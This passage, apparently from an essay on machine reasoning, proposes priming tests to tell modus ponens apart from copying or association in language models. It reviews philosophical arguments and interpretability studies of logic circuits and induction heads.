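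This doesn't quite show that the models can't tell the two arguments apart. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and people often write fallacies, so a model that could recognise the mistake may still predict "Ann had lunch". Chan and colleagues warn against using such outputs to judge a base model's reasoning, or assuming that an assistant-trained model works the same way. The word "Therefore" also cues the model to draw a conclusion, whereas the priming test is meant to show what happens without such a cue.

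### Separating copying from rule-following

To separate the explanations, the tester needs prompts for which they predict different outputs. The table gives the predictions of three simple hypotheses, not experimental results. Under strict copying, the model favours whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Under a two-way link, once the model has read two digits in one sentence, either digit makes it favour the other. Under modus ponens, only a valid inference affects the output.

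| First sentence | Second sentence | Digit measured | Strict copying | Two-way link | Modus ponens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a 3, there is an 8 | There is a 3 | 8 | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| There is an 8 if there is a 3 | There is a 3 | 8 | No change | Rise | Rise |
| If there is a 3, there is an 8 | There is the number after 2 | 8 | No change | Rise | Rise |
| If there is a 3, there is an 8 | There is an 8 | 3 | No change | Rise | No change |
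| There is a 3, or there is an 8 | There is a 3 | 8 | Rise | Rise | No change |
| If there is a 3, there is not an 8 | There is a 3 | 8 | Rise | Rise | No change or fall |

The tester can compute a single score by subtracting the average effect in the last three rows from the average effect in the first three. If every predicted rise has size x and nothing falls, the score is x for modus ponens, 0 for a two-way link and −x/3 for strict copying. The score would understate a model's use of the rule if the model also copies.

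In the rows with "or", a model that interprets "or" as "not both" should make 8 less likely after a 3, which would look like extra support for modus ponens. In the rows with "not", a model that correctly infers "there is not an 8" might still represent 8, which would look like copying. The tester should therefore publish each row along with the score, and check separately how the model interprets "or".

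With invented words, as in "If there is a zib, there is a mox", the model can't rely on a link between the two words from its training data. But all three hypotheses predict a rise here, so the tester still needs to run the whole table with the new words. If an invented word spans several tokens, the tester should add up their log-probabilities.

Another useful control is to retract the conditional. After "There is a 3", the tester adds, "The first sentence was a mistake." The effect should then disappear if the model inferred 8 from the conditional, but remain if the model was copying, because the original words are still in the prompt. The comparison prompt needs the same added sentence.

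The tester could also disable the induction heads and see whether the effect remains. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found only seven that both attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. If the effect survived without those seven, strict copying would be an unlikely explanation. If it disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret.

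First, induction heads don't always respond to repetition in the same way. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that repeat one of the options in an "or" statement. In Llama-2-7B, induction heads attended to the earlier mention in sentences where the repetition made sense, but not in matched control sentences. Actual copying may therefore depend on context in ways the strict-copying column leaves out.

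Second, a network can use copying to carry out an inference. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), a small model had to decide whether a statement such as "A → E" follows from five rules, including "A → B", "B → C", "C → D" and "D → E". Induction heads were crucial to its method. They can find an earlier "B" and move to what comes after it, which is what each link in the chain requires. So induction heads don't count against rule-following unless the network also uses them where the inference is invalid.

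### Whether models only associate

Some philosophers think they can already say what such tests would find. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Their paper responds to Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, who argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
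3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

Being rational here means that the premises of most of one's inferences entail or support their conclusions. Stoljar and Zhang defend the first step by saying that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to deny that it thinks than to call it a hopelessly irrational thinker. For the second, they argue that any beliefs ChatGPT could use as premises would be about patterns of words, and that such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world.

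Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first step. An irrational thinker makes bad inferences, but making a bad inference is still a way of thinking. A teacher who marks an inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made none. This seems right, but models may still be neither rational nor irrational, if they make no inferences at all and only pass from one thought to another by association.

To find out whether a transition between thoughts is associative, Gottlieb and colleagues ask what can change it, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do. Reasons don't break an association. Only two things do: meeting one half repeatedly without the other, called extinction, and attaching an opposite value to it, called counterconditioning. Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways to change what a language model does:

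- **More training on text** is extinction. A model that has only ever read "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will expect "furiously" after "sleep", but it will stop doing so once it has read enough text in which other words follow.
- **Training on human ratings** is counterconditioning. A model that tells users "that's a stupid question" gets low scores until it stops.
- **Changing a setting such as the temperature** doesn't act on any particular transition. It is more like putting electrodes in someone's brain.
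- **Talking to the model** is the difficult case. If a user says that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the model may stop calling it the capital of Texas, which looks like a response to a reason.

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like association. But they argue that acting for a reason requires believing it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change, so the user's message can't become a belief or a reason on which the model acts. They also consider whether a message could work rationally by directing the model's attention. On the account they use, attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, so this explanation would assume what the argument is meant to test.

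The claim about weights is the weakest part of the argument. A person who can't form lasting memories can still hear that a shop is closed and decide not to go. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for a model's representations of the world in its activations, the patterns of activity that arise as it processes a text and change with every message. Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim to have shown that models have beliefs, but if temporary states can represent that a shop is closed, it is hard to see why they couldn't also supply a reason not to go. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs.

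Gottlieb and colleagues' account of training is also open to question. Like Herrmann and Levinstein, Millière and Buckner warn against inferring how a model works from what developers trained it to do. Gottlieb and colleagues say they avoid this fallacy because they allow that models may have minds, but they still draw conclusions about a model's transitions from the kind of signal used to train it. Rewarding a student for correct proofs could also be called conditioning, and the student might still learn a rule.

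Another reply is that inference and association aren't sharply distinct. The philosopher Cameron Buckner treats the simplest inferences as flexible judgements of similarity. He describes lions that have learned to attack adult giraffes, which are normally too dangerous, when the giraffes are stuck in a sandy riverbed and can be attacked safely. On his view, a lion makes an inference when it judges a new case to be like the earlier ones. If he is right, a model whose transitions were all associative in Gottlieb and colleagues' sense could still make inferences.

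The cancelled conditional applies Gottlieb and colleagues' idea within a single prompt. If telling the model that the first sentence was a mistake removes the effect, the transition responds to something that looks like a reason. They could still deny that the message acted as a *rational* reason, because the weights stayed the same. But that would rule out in advance any evidence from a conversation, and the disagreement would no longer be about the model's behavior.

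### Logical form and subject matter

There is already evidence on whether models respond to logical form when a task calls for it. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models whether one could infer a conclusion from premises. The inferences included modus ponens and affirming the consequent, and some used words such as "might" and "must". In the main version of the test, the models could answer only yes or no.

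Every model made some basic mistakes, although larger models generally did better and written reasoning helped. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The controls are more useful. Holliday and colleagues repeated each inference with nonsense words, as in "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", and with the premises in the opposite order. A model's rate of yes answers to the nonsense version correlated at 0.85 with its rate for the ordinary one. The models' answers therefore depended largely on the form of the argument, whether or not they judged that form correctly.

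A network can also learn logical concepts that nobody built in. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested language models on a task that psychologists have used with people. The learner sees sets of coloured shapes, finds out which are "wudsy", and has to work out the rule, such as "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object". The language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier programs, which start with a library of logical concepts. The models also made different predictions from those programs about which rules people infer, so they don't seem to be reimplementing them.

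This weakens the argument that networks can't follow logical rules because they start without any. But Loo and colleagues deliberately tested whether models can form logically structured thoughts, not whether they reason correctly from them, so the result isn't evidence that models apply modus ponens, automatically or otherwise.

Subject matter does affect models' reasoning. People tend to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and some studies have found similar effects in models. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the cause inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and traced the answer to three stages:

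1. The model starts to repeat the first premise, which would give the wrong answer, "B".
2. Induction heads detect that "B" has occurred twice, and another head suppresses it.
3. Further heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the answer.

The same circuit was still necessary when real words replaced the letters, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." But other heads, which encode common knowledge, also affected the answer. Kim and colleagues found signs that this interference grows with model size.

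That interference is a reason to use digits and invented words in the priming test, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a rule, since a person can know that an argument is invalid and still be drawn to a believable conclusion. The circuit is a bigger problem for the rule hypothesis, because suppressing a repeated term and giving the remaining one is very close to the trick that Chan and colleagues describe with Ann and Sam. If that is all the circuit does, it might also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which doesn't follow.

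### What circuits show about modus ponens

Two later studies used problems that are harder to solve by copying. In *A Implies B* (2024), a typical prompt contains two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", followed by a statement of which of A, B and D are true and a question about C. The researchers studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B just before each model began its answer. They ran each problem twice, asking about C and then about E, and moved the activity of individual heads from one run to the other to see which heads changed the answer.

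All three models contained four kinds of attention heads: those that find the rule the question is about, those that pass that information on, those that look up the relevant facts, and those that choose the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads accounted for about 94% of the effect of changing the question, and leaving out any one kind removed most of that effect. Gemma-2-27B also had heads that attend to "and" and "or" in the rules. Changing one word to the other strongly affected these heads' influence on the answer, which simple copying doesn't predict.

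Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 11 kinds of logical rule. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. In one pair of problems, A is true and C is defined as "not A or not B". B is false in the first prompt, so C is true, and B is true in the second, so C is false. Since the prompts are otherwise identical, a model can't get both right just by repeating whichever word it saw near C.

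When the facts came first, the two Qwen3 models got both problems in a pair right about 76% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 38% of the time and Mistral-7B 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues then traced the computation in the pairs each model got right. The facts mattered mostly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late ones. In the middle layers, the models also seemed to look up which value belonged to which letter. The Qwen results are more convincing, because many of the pairs Llama and Mistral got right could have been lucky guesses.

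These studies make it unlikely that copying alone explains how models handle logic when asked. They don't show that models draw conclusions without being asked, and *A Implies B* gives some reason to doubt that they do. It describes the models as "lazy" because the main circuit does little with the rules and facts until the question appears. Three-layer networks trained only on this task, however, already held part of the answer by the second layer.

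The laziness may come partly from the method. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so comparing them can't reveal any work the model does before that point. The prompts also began with four or six worked examples that always put the question after the premises, which may have led the models to do the work only after the question.

If the models really are lazy, the priming test could show no effect even in a model that applies modus ponens perfectly when asked. The tester should therefore run every row of the table twice, once with the bus sentence and once with the direct question. If the pattern for modus ponens appears only with the question, the model can apply the rule but does so only when asked, unlike the people in the digit experiments (if that result holds up). If the pattern appears with neither, the model probably can't apply the rule to these sentences at all.
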